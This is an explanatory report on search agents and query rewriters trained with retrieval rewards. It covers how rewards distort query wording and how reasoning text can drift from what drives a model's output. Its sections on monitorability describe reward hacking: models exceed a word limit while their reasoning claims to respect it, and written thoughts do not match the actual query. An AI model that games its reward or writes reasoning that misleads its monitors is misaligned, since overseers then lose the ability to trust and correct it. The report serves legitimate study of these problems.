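# Query rewriters and search agents trained with retrieval rewards: what happens to their queries and their reasoning

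## What are query rewriters and search agents, and what are they rewarded for?

Query rewriters and search agents are language models that write search engine queries on a person's behalf. Many developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The score normally depends on what the query retrieved or on the answer the model reached with it, not on how the query reads. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example of what can result. The system received "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace", a quiz clue about Tolstoy with its small words removed, and produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" A person can still guess the topic, but the rewrite drops "count" and "war" and repeats "peace"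 for no apparent reason.

### What each system writes

A query rewriter turns a user's question into one query and passes it to the search engine, or retriever, which returns a ranked list of documents. In *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), Zhu, Yuan and colleagues describe its job as closing the gap between the words people type and the words the documents use. For example, someone who types "heart attack" may need papers that only mention "myocardial infarction". Before language models, rewriters added related terms from a dictionary or words from the first batch of results.

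Some newer rewriters also write out their reasoning before the query. The rewriter in *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) puts this reasoning in a marked block, then writes the query in a form that depends on the search engine. It writes a Boolean expression, which joins search terms with AND and OR, for databases of medical literature, and a phrase in natural language for engines that compare meanings.

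A search agent keeps working after it receives the first results. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. The model writes its reasoning, then a query between two markers. When an external program detects the closing marker, it sends the query to the retriever and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches its step limit. The prompt prescribes this layout and little else, because Jin and colleagues wanted to see what the model would learn to do by itself.

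Here is a made-up run, or trajectory, for the question "Which river runs past the home town of the director of *Jaws*?"

| Part | Who or what wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Model | I need to know who directed *Jaws*. |
| Query | Model | director of the 1975 film Jaws |
| Results | Retriever | *Jaws*, Steven Spielberg's thriller about a shark, opened in 1975 ... |
| Reasoning text | Model | The director is Steven Spielberg. Now I need his birthplace. |
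| Query | Model | Steven Spielberg birthplace |
| Results | Retriever | Spielberg, a native of Cincinnati, Ohio, ... |
| Reasoning text | Model | Cincinnati lies on the Ohio River, so I can answer. |
| Answer | Model | The Ohio River |

Real trajectories on question-answering tests are often about this short. The trained agents compared in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) averaged roughly one to three searches per question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) still uses nearly the same prompt and limits the model to four turns.

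If the model produces neither a proper query nor an answer, the Search-R1 program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." into the trajectory. Readers who don't know this might mistake the line for the model's own reasoning.

### Retrievers, and how to score what they return

Two kinds of retriever matter here, BM25 and dense retrievers. BM25 scores each document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for document length. It ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same query. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into a long list of numbers, then ranks the documents by how well their numbers match the query's. It can connect "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" even though the two phrases share no words.

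Dense retrieval is also slower. Jiang and colleagues ran 13,332 queries on a collection of 5.42 million documents, which took 12,232 seconds with a dense retriever and 352 seconds with BM25, including the time to write the queries. This difference matters in training, because the retriever has to run for every query the model tries. The search engine is also often a single fixed program. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, the tool is described as web search, but every query goes to one dense retriever, E5.

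The commonest measure of a query's success in this report is Recall@K, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first K results:

Recall@K = (relevant documents in the first K results) / (all relevant documents)

Recall@K is the share of relevant papers that appear in a query's first K results. If a collection has eight relevant papers and a query returns six of them in its first ten results, Recall@10 is 6/8, or 0.75. If the other two appear in the first 100, Recall@100 is 1. Neither the order of the first K results nor the number of irrelevant papers among them affects the score. Jiang and colleagues set K at 3,000 for their literature searches, so a query with eight relevant papers to find could return all eight along with 2,992 irrelevant ones and still score 1.

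NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) measures the quality of the ranking, and relevant documents count for more the closer they are to the top. Exact match is 1 if the model's final answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

### Learning from a score

A developer can get a language model to search without rewarding it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*. One is to prompt the model with instructions and perhaps some examples, and the other is supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate recorded searches. They argue that both methods fix the pattern of search in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model has no pattern to copy and learns by trial and error which searches lead to a reward.

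Roughly speaking, in each round of training the model writes several different texts in response to a question. Each text gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make texts with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times with other questions.

"Above average" has an exact meaning in one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, give the formula:

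advantage of a text = (its score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a rewriter tries four queries for one question and they reach a Recall@10 of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The first query has an advantage of about +1.4, so its wording becomes more likely. The last has an advantage of about −1.4, so its wording becomes less likely. The middle two have an advantage of 0, so they have no effect in either direction. The main alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network to predict the score and compares the actual score with that prediction.

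Search-R1 applies the training adjustment only to words the model wrote, not to the documents the retriever inserted. Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting version, though some later methods leave it out. The starting version wrote ordinary language, so the penalty gives readable text at least some indirect protection.

### The rewards

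A retrieval reward depends on the documents that a query brings back. Jiang and colleagues choose the measure to suit the task: Recall@K for literature search, NDCG for the classic retrieval tests and, for questions with a short answer, how high a document containing that answer ranks. To compute such a reward, developers need to know the right documents or answers, but they don't need examples of good queries. Jiang and colleagues consider this a main advantage of the method, since good examples are expensive and may not be the best possible queries. It also means that nothing shows the model what a query should look like. Two queries that bring back the same documents in the same order earn the same retrieval reward, even if one is a clear question and the other a list of nouns.

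An answer reward scores only the final answer. Jin and colleagues use only exact match. The queries affect the reward indirectly, because a good search makes a correct answer more likely. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model read it in a document or remembered it after a search that found nothing. Other agents are trained with F1 instead, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the reference.

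A format reward is for structure: whether the reasoning stands inside its markers, for example, and the query inside its own. It concerns the container and not the contents. Jin and colleagues did without one because their model already kept to the layout. *SmartSearch* (2026) describes the usual practice in earlier work as a sum,

r = r_outcome + λ · r_format

where r_outcome is the answer reward and λ a number that sets how much the format counts. The whole trajectory gets this one score, however many thoughts and queries it contains. As *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, puts it, such methods treat retrieval and reasoning as black boxes.

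Query rewriters and search agents can be trained with the same kinds of reward. The rewriter in the Gandhi case was rewarded for the answers that came back, and some search agents are rewarded for the documents they find. Newer designs also add process rewards, which score the steps along the way. *SmartSearch* scores each intermediate query, and Lin and colleagues list rewards for new information and penalties for redundant searches. These rewards give the trainer more detailed feedback on how useful each step is, but they don't measure how well it reads. A few designs directly reward the link between the reasoning and the search.

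### Legible, informative, faithful

"Readable" can refer to three different properties of a trained system's text, and a single line can have some of them without the others. Text is *legible* if a person can read it as ordinary language. It is *informative* if a reader can tell from it which search will follow and what the search is for. It is *faithful* if it states the considerations that actually produced the query or the answer.

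Take a query such as this one, again made up:

("myocardial infarction" OR "heart attack") AND aspirin AND prevention

A medical librarian can understand this query at a glance, although nobody talks like that and it is not legible by the definition above. It searches for papers that use either name for the condition and also mention aspirin and prevention, and its purpose is clearer than that of many grammatical questions. So a drop in fluency, which is easy to measure, does not by itself show that queries have become harder for a reader to understand.

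The reverse case is a thought that is legible but has almost no content, such as "Let me consider this carefully. I should gather more information before I answer." It would fit before any query in any trajectory.

Faithfulness is harder, because a text can pass both of the other tests and fail this one. In the *Jaws* example, the agent might write "Now I need his birthplace", as before, but then search for "Steven Spielberg Cincinnati Ohio". The thought is clear and tells the reader what sort of search to expect, but no search result had mentioned Cincinnati. The model has put a remembered answer into the query, a habit known as knowledge injection. The search now checks a guess, while the thought says the agent still needs to find the birthplace. Someone who read only the thought would misunderstand why the query contains those words.

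Here the mismatch is visible in the query, but often there will be no such trace. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Correctness* that written steps don't necessarily reveal what caused a model's output, and may be plausible explanations after the fact. To find out whether the steps influenced the output, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering the reasoning text and checking whether the output changes.

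Most published faithfulness scores for search agents use a weaker test. Zhou and colleagues propose Think-Search faithfulness, which counts a query as faithful if it follows from a knowledge gap stated or implied in the reasoning text just before it. Another model judges this from the reasoning text and the query. This is a reasonable test of whether the two belong together, and the empty thought above should fail it. But a pair would pass even if the model had already chosen its query and then wrote a thought to match. Think-Search faithfulness is therefore closer to a test of whether the reasoning text is informative than of whether it is faithful in the sense used here. The test doesn't apply to the Gandhi rewriter, which wrote only the query.

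## Why would such a reward change the wording of a query or of the reasoning?

Queries that produce the same ranking earn the same retrieval reward, so training can favour one wording over another only where the ranking changes. BM25 adds up points word by word, so anyone who has the word counts can redo the sum by hand. A dense retriever's score can't be checked this way. The reasoning text never reaches the retriever, so the reward depends on it only indirectly. The formulas can be used to predict what training should favour, but only experiments can show whether trained systems write that way.

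### Queries for BM25

Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give a widely used version of the BM25 formula. The score of a document D for a query Q is a sum with one contribution for each different word t in the query:

score(D, Q) = Σₜ IDF(t) × [(k₁ + 1) · tf / (tf + k₁ · L)] × [(k₃ + 1) · qtf / (k₃ + qtf)]

- **tf** is the number of times t occurs in the document. If it is 0, the word contributes nothing.
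- **IDF(t)** is the weight for rarity, log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)], where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain t.
- **L** adjusts for length. It equals 1 − b + b · (length of D / average length).
- **k₁** and **b** are settings. With a low k₁, further occurrences of a word in the document soon stop adding much, and b controls how strongly length counts.
- **qtf** is the number of times t occurs in the query, and **k₃** controls how much that number matters.

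If k₃ is 0, the last bracket is always 1, so repeating a query word has no effect. As k₃ grows without limit, the bracket approaches qtf, so a word written twice counts double. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that many modern search programs count repeated words linearly like this.

Now suppose that "peace" occurs only in document A, where it contributes 2.0 points, and "gandhi" only in document B, where it contributes 2.5.

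| Query | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| gandhi peace | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| gandhi peace peace | 4.0 | 2.5 | A |

If A is the only relevant document, Recall@1 is 0 for the first query and 1 for the second, so training makes the repetition more likely. The second "peace" adds no information for a human reader, but it doubles the word's weight. Since a rewriter can repeat a word any number of times, it can set almost any ratio between the weights of its words. Buck and colleagues interpret their own rewriter's repetitions as this kind of weighting, although its queries went to a neural question-answering system rather than to BM25.

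The size of the effect depends on the version of the formula. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook page, recommends a k₃ between 1.2 and 2. At 1.2, the second "peace" raises A only to 2.75, which is still enough to win. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that the BRIGHT benchmark, which has long and difficult queries, used a poorly documented variant that also adjusts for query length. With their default settings, a second occurrence in a very short query would increase the word's contribution by only about a fifth. So the best wording for one BM25 program may not be the best for another.

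The rarity weight (IDF) explains why function words tend to disappear. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 1,000 of them has an IDF of about 6.9. If "of" occurs in 900,000, its IDF is about −2.2, so containing it lowers a document's score. Stanford NLP calls this presumably undesirable and mentions that a program can replace negative values with 0. "Of" then has no effect on the score, but it still takes up space, which matters if the query has a maximum length. Question words can be more harmful. If "what" occurs in 100,000 documents, its IDF is +2.2, and it raises the score of every page that contains it, whatever the page is about.

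The form of a word matters because BM25 compares strings of letters. If the relevant papers use "vaccination" rather than "vaccinate", putting "vaccinate" in the query adds nothing to their scores. A rewriter can include both forms when it is unclear which one the papers use, because a word that matches no document doesn't lower any document's score. Many search programs strip word endings before comparing words, so in those programs writing both forms has the same effect as repeating one.

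*QUESTER* (Satouf, Zong and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to write keywords for BM25, with a reward based on NDCG. The prompt instructed the model to output only unique, single-word keywords, but for the search "veggie chicken", the trained model wrote twelve short phrases, among them "chicken vegetable dish" and "veggie chicken salad". The phrases are easy to read, and a person would probably take them for alternative searches. BM25 merges them into one list of words, with "chicken" counted 12 times, "vegetable" 6, "veggie" 5 and "recipe" 4. Although one example can't show that 12 to 6 is a good ratio of "chicken" to "vegetable", or that the model repeated words because repetition gives them more weight, repetition could raise the reward, which gave no credit for following the instruction to avoid it.

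### Queries for a dense retriever

To compare its two lists of numbers, u for the query and v for the document, a dense retriever multiplies them in pairs and adds up the results:

score(D, Q) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

Unlike the terms in the BM25 sum, the numbers in u don't each stand for a word. The neural network computes u from the whole query, so each word can change every number, by an amount that depends on the other words. A second "peace" might move the query closer to documents about peace, or make hardly any difference. Word order and function words can matter too. The reward favours whatever wording gives the relevant documents higher scores than other documents.

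Which wordings improve retrieval depends largely on the text the retriever was trained on. Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check. Rewrites by GPT-4o raised the NDCG of BM25 from 44.2 to 59.1 out of 100, but lowered that of BGE, a dense retriever, from 82.5 to 72.2. BGE had been trained on part of FEVER, and Jiang and colleagues think the rewrites strayed from the patterns it had learned. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of content, and some rewrites may have lowered the score by adding a misleading fact.

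If they are right, a dense retriever trained on ordinary questions should help keep queries worded as ordinary questions, because those resemble its training data. That would be an accidental benefit, and the reward would still favour an odd phrase that happened to move the query's vector in a useful direction. A reader can work out what "peace peace" does in a BM25 query, but to learn what a phrase does in a dense query, the reader has to delete it, run the search again and compare the results. Even then, the finding may not hold for the next query.

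### How the reward reaches the reasoning text

Let x be the user's question, z the reasoning text, or thought, and q the query. The model writes z with probability p(z|x) and then q with probability p(q|x, z). R(q) is the retrieval reward. Training tries to raise the average reward:

J = Σ_z p(z|x) · Σ_q p(q|x, z) · R(q)

The inner sum is the average reward of the queries that follow a particular thought. If we call it V(z), the objective becomes

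J = Σ_z p(z|x) · V(z)

Now imagine that the model had a separate adjustable weight for each possible thought, and that a higher weight made the thought more probable. With the standard conversion from weights to probabilities, a small increase in the weight of z changes J at the rate

p(z|x) · (V(z) − J)

Training makes a thought more likely if the queries after it receive an above-average reward, and less likely if their reward is below average. The objective has no term for whether the thought is true or readable.

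Here are four made-up thoughts for a question about aspirin and heart attacks. If they are equally likely at the start, J is 0.6.

| Thought | V(z) | V(z) − J |
|---|---|---|
| Papers often call a heart attack a myocardial infarction, so I need both names. | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| heart att = MI, both | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| The user is a cardiologist, so I need the medical name as well. | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Let me think about this carefully. | 0.3 | −0.3 |

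The clear explanation, the shorthand and the invented claim about the user all get the same reward because they lead to equally good queries. The empty sentence gets a lower reward only because worse queries follow it. If the model wrote the same queries whatever its reasoning, all four would get the same reward.

In actual training, each thought is followed by one sampled query, so the reward reflects that query and not the average V(z). Methods such as GRPO also apply the same advantage to every word the model wrote in a run, so a pointless sentence in a successful run becomes more likely along with the useful ones. These accidents should cancel out over enough runs, but training is finite, so some of the drift may serve no purpose. A real model also has no separate weight for each thought. The same network writes thoughts and queries, so an adjustment that turns queries into keyword lists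 may make the thoughts terser as well. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports side effects on reasoning text from training that scored only the outputs.

For a search agent with an answer reward, R(q) becomes the average reward over everything that can follow the query. The same argument applies to each thought in the trajectory. An agent's thoughts also stay in its context for the rest of the run, so a note such as "The director is Steven Spielberg" can also raise the reward because its content helps with a later step.

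Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested the same kind of objective outside search. They trained three models on three tasks with rewards that depended only on the output and conflicted with the purpose of the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but they rewarded responses that exceeded it. The trained models always exceeded the limit, sometimes threefold, while their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. Across all three tasks, another language model that read only the prompts and the reasoning flagged 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward.

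Yan and Hewitt deliberately made the prompt and reward conflict sharply. A retrieval reward mostly agrees with its prompt, since both favour finding the right documents, so the gap between thought and query should usually be smaller than in their experiment. The thoughts would probably discuss the topic sensibly but not mention, for example, why the query contains the same word three times.

### When the query needs the thought

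So a thought keeps its content under this kind of training if better queries depend on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that pass each word through a fixed number of layers. Results from the late layers can get back to the early ones only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text.

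A model can probably add "myocardial infarction" to a query about heart attacks without writing anything first, because this takes only one association. V(z) will then be about the same for every thought, so the reward will barely affect what the thought contains. But an agent that has read the birth dates of five founders and must search for the university of the youngest has to compare the dates before it can write the name. If it can't do so internally, thoughts that work through the comparison will lead to better queries, and training will make those thoughts more likely. A stronger model may manage the comparison without writing it down, so the need for a thought depends on the model as well as the question.

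If the query doesn't depend on the thought, J alone doesn't push the thought to be shorter, but other parts of the training set-up can. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, lists rewards that limit the length of reasoning to save computation. Even a plain cap on output length has some effect, because a thought that reaches the cap leaves no room for a query and gets no reward.

A thought that the model needs for its task is safer, but that need protects only the thought's usefulness to the model, not its wording. The shorthand in the table above is as useful to the model as the full sentence. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could in principle give words private meanings, though they think current models mostly use words as people do. A necessary thought can also leave out some of what influenced the output. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*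 (2026) reports cases where the task required the reasoning, yet someone reading it still missed what had shaped the result. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, and the cause is not yet known.

### What holds the wording in place

A habit of the starting model that costs no reward can survive simply because nothing pushes against it. The KL penalty adds an active pull towards that model. If y stands for everything the model writes, thought and query together, the objective becomes

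J_KL = average reward − β · KL

KL = Σ_y p(y|x) · log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]

where p₀ is the starting model. KL is 0 if the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours texts that the starting model rarely wrote. The number β sets the price of moving away. Jiang and colleagues include such a term to keep training stable.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best possible model under this objective, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole trajectory:

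p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two texts a and b, it follows that

p*(a|x) / p*(b|x) = [p₀(a|x) / p₀(b|x)] · exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times more likely to write a clear query than a garbled one. If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1 for any β above 0. Now suppose the garbled query earns 0.05 more. With β at 0.1, the clear query is about 600 times more likely. At 0.01 it is about 7 times more likely, and at 0.001 the model would almost always write the garbled one. A small β can thus preserve habits that don't reduce the reward, yet give almost no protection to habits that reduce it slightly. These ratios apply at the end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it.

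The formula also covers thoughts. Adding up over all the queries that can follow a thought gives

p*(z|x) ∝ p₀(z|x) · Σ_q p₀(q|x, z) · exp(R(q)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Two thoughts that lead to the same queries with the same probabilities keep their original ratio. In the aspirin example, the full sentence would therefore beat the shorthand, assuming the starting model preferred full sentences. But the penalty protects any habit of the starting model, including polite filler and plausible explanations that aren't true.

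The strength of the pull doesn't depend on β alone. It also depends on how developers estimate KL from the texts the model writes, and on whether they add the estimate to the reward or directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared four combinations of estimator and placement. Only one gave the correct adjustment on average, and two of the other three made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

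Dropping the penalty altogether can also improve retrieval. Satouf and colleagues tried three values of β and measured the average NDCG over 15 test collections. It was 45.5 with no penalty, 43.5 at 0.01 and 41.0 at 0.05, compared with 40.2 for BM25 with the users' original queries. The stronger penalty thus removed most of the gain over the original queries. On six of the collections, though, a β of 0.01 did better than no penalty. Satouf and colleagues chose zero, as would a developer who looked only at these scores. The test didn't measure whether the penalty made the queries easier to read.

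The remaining option is to reward the language itself as well as its format, for instance with a fluency score. Such a score would favour the full sentence about myocardial infarction over the shorthand, but not over the equally fluent claim that the user is a cardiologist. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the reasoning text directly, for example towards a certain style, may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision.

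## What did the first reward-trained rewriters learn to write?

Researchers were training query rewriters with search rewards by 2017. Unlike DeepRetrieval, which began as a general-purpose language model, these early rewriters were small neural networks that learned English only through their training for the task. Some wrote badly even before they were trained with rewards, so working out how much of their odd wording came from the reward takes some care.

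### Words picked from the first results

The rewriter in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Nogueira and Cho, 2017) selects individual words rather than composing sentences. It runs the user's query through a BM25 search engine and collects candidate words from the query and from the first 300 words of up to seven returned Wikipedia articles. A neural network gives each candidate a probability based on the query and the words around the candidate. The chosen words become the new query, and the reward is the Recall@40 of the second search.

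Nogueira and Cho tested this on three tasks: finding the paragraphs of a Wikipedia section from its title, finding the Wikipedia article that answers a *Jeopardy!* quiz clue, and finding the papers that a given paper cites. The best version raised Recall@40 from 43.6% to 47.9% on the first task, from 23.4% to 33.7% on the second, and from 12.9% to 15.1% on the third. They report a relative improvement of 5 to 20% over strong alternatives, such as older methods that also take words from the first results but choose them by a fixed formula. The relative improvement over the original *Jeopardy!* clues was about 44%.

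The query "Daikon Cultivation" became "Daikon Cultivation root seed grow fast-growing Chinese leaves". A paper title, "The Cross Entropy Method for Fast Policy Search", became "Cross Entropy Fast Policy Reinforcement Learning policies global search optimization biased". Neither rewrite is ordinary language, but a reader can see what each search is about and why most of the added words might help, although the reason for adding "biased" is unclear.

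The same rewriter also chose words such as "the", which Nogueira and Cho attribute to their reward not penalising neutral words. The version with the best recall wrote 47 words per query on average. Another version, which chose its words one at a time and could take earlier choices into account, averaged 15, and its recall was at most half a percentage point lower on each task. So most of the words in the longer queries added very little to recall.

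The choice of words also depended on the training task. For the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the rewriter trained to find Wikipedia paragraphs chose words such as "accreditation" and "serves". The one trained on quiz clues chose "Tunxis" and "Quinebaug", and the one trained on citations chose "library" and "arts center". Nogueira and Cho say the quiz-trained rewriter tended to choose proper nouns because they are more likely to be answers. Someone who didn't know about the quiz training would probably think the user had asked about "Tunxis".

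### ActiveQA

The Gandhi rewrite at the start of this report came from ActiveQA, a system for rephrasing whole questions that Buck, Bulian and colleagues introduced in *Ask the Right Questions* (2017). It worked on SearchQA, a collection of more than 140,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, each stored with its answer and snippets from a Google search. The clues are in lower case and lack stop words, common words such as "this" and "of". A neural network called BiDAF read ten snippets and picked a stretch of text as its answer. ActiveQA could only send questions to BiDAF and had no access to its inner workings.

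The snippets for each clue were fixed, so ActiveQA's rewrites couldn't retrieve better documents. They could only change which span of text BiDAF picked as its answer, and the reward was that answer's F1 score.

Little data existed for teaching a model to paraphrase English, so Buck and colleagues first trained a translation model on United Nations documents in six languages, then had it translate from English into English. It paraphrased poorly, turning "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?" into "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" After more training on about 1.5 million pairs of similar questions, it rewrote the same question as "What year did superbowl take place?", which is fluent but omits the month, the day and the number 50.

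Reinforcement learning then ran for 100,000 steps, with this objective:

average of [R(q) − B] + λ · H

R(q) is the F1 score for rewrite q, B is the average F1 of the model's rewrites for the same clue, and H is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. The weight λ was 0.001. The objective has no KL penalty, so it did not penalize the model for drifting from its fluent starting version.

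In use, the system wrote 20 rewrites of each clue and sent them all to BiDAF. A separate network, the selector, then chose one of the answers.

### How the wording changed

Buck and colleagues later analyzed the system's language, using the top rewrite for each of about 12,000 development questions not used directly in training. They compared the stripped clues with the rewrites from before and after reinforcement learning.

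| | Stripped clue | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Mean term frequency (1 means no repeated words) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Fluency, scored by a separate language model | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| Document frequency (how common the words are) | Highest | Lower than the clue | Lower than the clue |

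The starting model turned the Gandhi clue into "Who influenced count wrote war?" This is imperfect English, but it has the form of a question, and most of the starting model's rewrites were well-formed. It wrote more fluent questions from the same clues, so the clues' keyword style can't by itself explain the broken rewrites.

The clues may have had an indirect effect, though. BiDAF had learned to answer questions from stripped clues, and Buck and colleagues note that this made rewrites close to the clue a safe choice. The starting model's fluent rewrites scored lower than the clues, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fluency from that of missing content. Some of the loss must come from missing content, since the rewrite "Who influenced count wrote war?" no longer mentions Gandhi or peace.

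Here are three more clues with their rewrites:

| Stripped clue | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| cleveland peninsula 40 miles northwest ketchikan state | The cleveland peninsula 40 miles? | What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state? |
| tertiary period, india plowed eurasia highest mountain range formed | (asks which mountain range in Eurasia is the highest) | What is name were tertiary period in india plowed eurasia? |
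| tess ocean, tinker bell, charlotte spider | What ocean tess tinker bell? | What is name tess ocean tinker bell link charlotte spider? |

BiDAF gave the correct answers to all three final rewrites: Alaska, the Himalayas and Julia Roberts, who played or voiced all three characters. The Himalayas rewrite is the least informative because it dropped "highest mountain range", so a reader can't tell what the question is. BiDAF still found the answer, presumably because the snippets were about the mountains anyway.

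Almost every rewrite began with "What is name". Buck and colleagues report a share of 99.8%, but they also count 165 rewrites with three other openings, which would be more than 1% of 12,000. The starting model had used "What is name" as an opening only nine times, and none of the clues began with it.

### Did ActiveQA rediscover term weighting?

Buck and colleagues argue that ActiveQA rediscovered classic search techniques. In their view, it gave informative words more weight by choosing rare ones and repeating them, and it did something like stemming (stripping word endings). They suggest that BiDAF worked much like a search engine, ranking snippets by how well they matched the question, so ActiveQA earned reward for using the same techniques.

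The figures partly support this. Repetition rose after reinforcement learning: 12.5% of the rewrites contained different forms of the same word, and twice as many rewrites as clues had several words with the same stem. But the rewrites from before reinforcement learning also used rarer words than the clues, which Buck and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the translation data and the quiz. The low document frequency after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model to prefer rare words.

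"State" and "city", which are repeated several times in the published examples, are common words that name the kind of answer the clue wants. Repeating "state" may have steered BiDAF towards the name of a state, which would be a sensible trick, though not quite the classic one of favouring rare words. Other repeats were of "is", in openings such as "What is name is", and have no obvious connection with the topic. Buck and colleagues mention removing the prefix only for their fluency measurements, so the average length of 11.9 words may include it. If it does, the rest of the rewrite was about nine words long, slightly shorter than the clue.

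The prefix itself fits the explanation poorly. Buck and colleagues call it puzzling and suggest that it may be there because nearly all the answers are names of some kind. BiDAF's answers to the original clues offer a further hint. For the Alaska clue, it had already found the right place in the snippets, but it returned a passage of more than a hundred words that began with "alaska". F1 combines precision P, the share of the returned words that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct words that were returned:

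F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With precision of about 0.01 and recall of 1, the long passage had an F1 of 0.02. After the rewrite, BiDAF returned "alaska" alone and scored 1. The same thing happened in the Julia Roberts example. Term weighting helps a system find the right passage, but it doesn't obviously help it decide where the answer ends. A prefix indicating that the answer is a name might. Deleting "What is name" from the rewrites and running BiDAF again would be a simple test, but neither paper reports one.

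The prefix could also be partly an accident of training. Buck and colleagues found that the model sometimes settled on one meaningless question for every clue and still earned a fair reward, because BiDAF strongly favored text that looked like an answer. The entropy term usually prevented this, but a fixed opening could be a milder form of the same problem. The model used the prefix even on image captions, where no one was looking for a name. It rewrote "a street light with a red arrow pointing left", a grammatical phrase rather than a stripped clue, as "what is name a street light with red arrow pointing left?"

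ActiveQA also invented words. It sometimes changed "dense" to "densey", which no ordinary keyword search would match. BiDAF could still recognise "dense" in it because it builds its representation of a word partly from the letters, and Buck and colleagues see no other justification for such forms. That explains why "densey" did little harm, but not why ActiveQA wrote it. ActiveQA assembled words from fragments, and other slips, such as "jug webb" for the politician Jim Webb and "onfboard" for "surfboard", look like plain mistakes. The reward would correct a mistake only if it made BiDAF's answer worse.

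### How much did the new wording help?

The full system performed much better than BiDAF did with the original clues, but most of the improvement came from having 20 answers to choose from. These are the F1 scores on the test set, out of 100:

| Source of the questions | One question per clue | Selector chooses among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped clues | 34.6 | – |
| Subsets of 3 to 6 words from the clue | 29.0 | 42.8 |
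| Rewriter before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Rewriter after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

With a selector, even simple subsets of the clue's words scored 42.8. Reinforcement learning added 2.7 points to the starting model's score with its own selector. A single rewrite after reinforcement learning beat the original clue by 2.2 points on the test set but by only 0.3 on the development set. Buck and colleagues took the rewrites for their language analysis from the development set, so the strange wording they analysed was hardly better for BiDAF than the original clues.

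Variety can help even when the individual questions make little sense. One clue was "utah jazz retired 12 jersey", and the answer was the basketball player John Stockton. BiDAF answered "karl malone" to both the clue and the top rewrite, "What is name did utah jazz retired jersey jersey?" Another rewrite, "What is name is name where utah jazz is retired jersey jersey?", produced the right answer, but the selector didn't pick it. Neither rewrite contains the number 12, which identifies Stockton, so the correct answer looks like luck.

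In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) used variety more deliberately. They trained ten rewriters on separate parts of the data and used another network to evaluate the answers. The rewrites differed more from one another, and F1 with BiDAF rose to 49.0. But when they replaced BiDAF with BERT, a stronger language model, F1 was 69.1 with or without the rewriters. A perfect selector would have reached 75.4, so some rewrites did lead to better answers, but the system did not reliably select them.

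The results for document search were more favourable. When Nogueira and colleagues used BERT to re-rank the documents that BM25 found, their rewriters still beat the best older expansion method by a small margin on all three tasks. This is most likely because BERT can only re-rank what the first search returns, so a better query still helps. With the quiz clues, the snippets were fixed, and much of the rewrites' gain with BiDAF may have come from compensating for a weak reader.

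### The negotiation agents

Buck and colleagues compare their findings with those of Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017), who trained two programs to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own private values for the items, worth 10 points in all, and its reward was the total value of the items it got. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised against each other.

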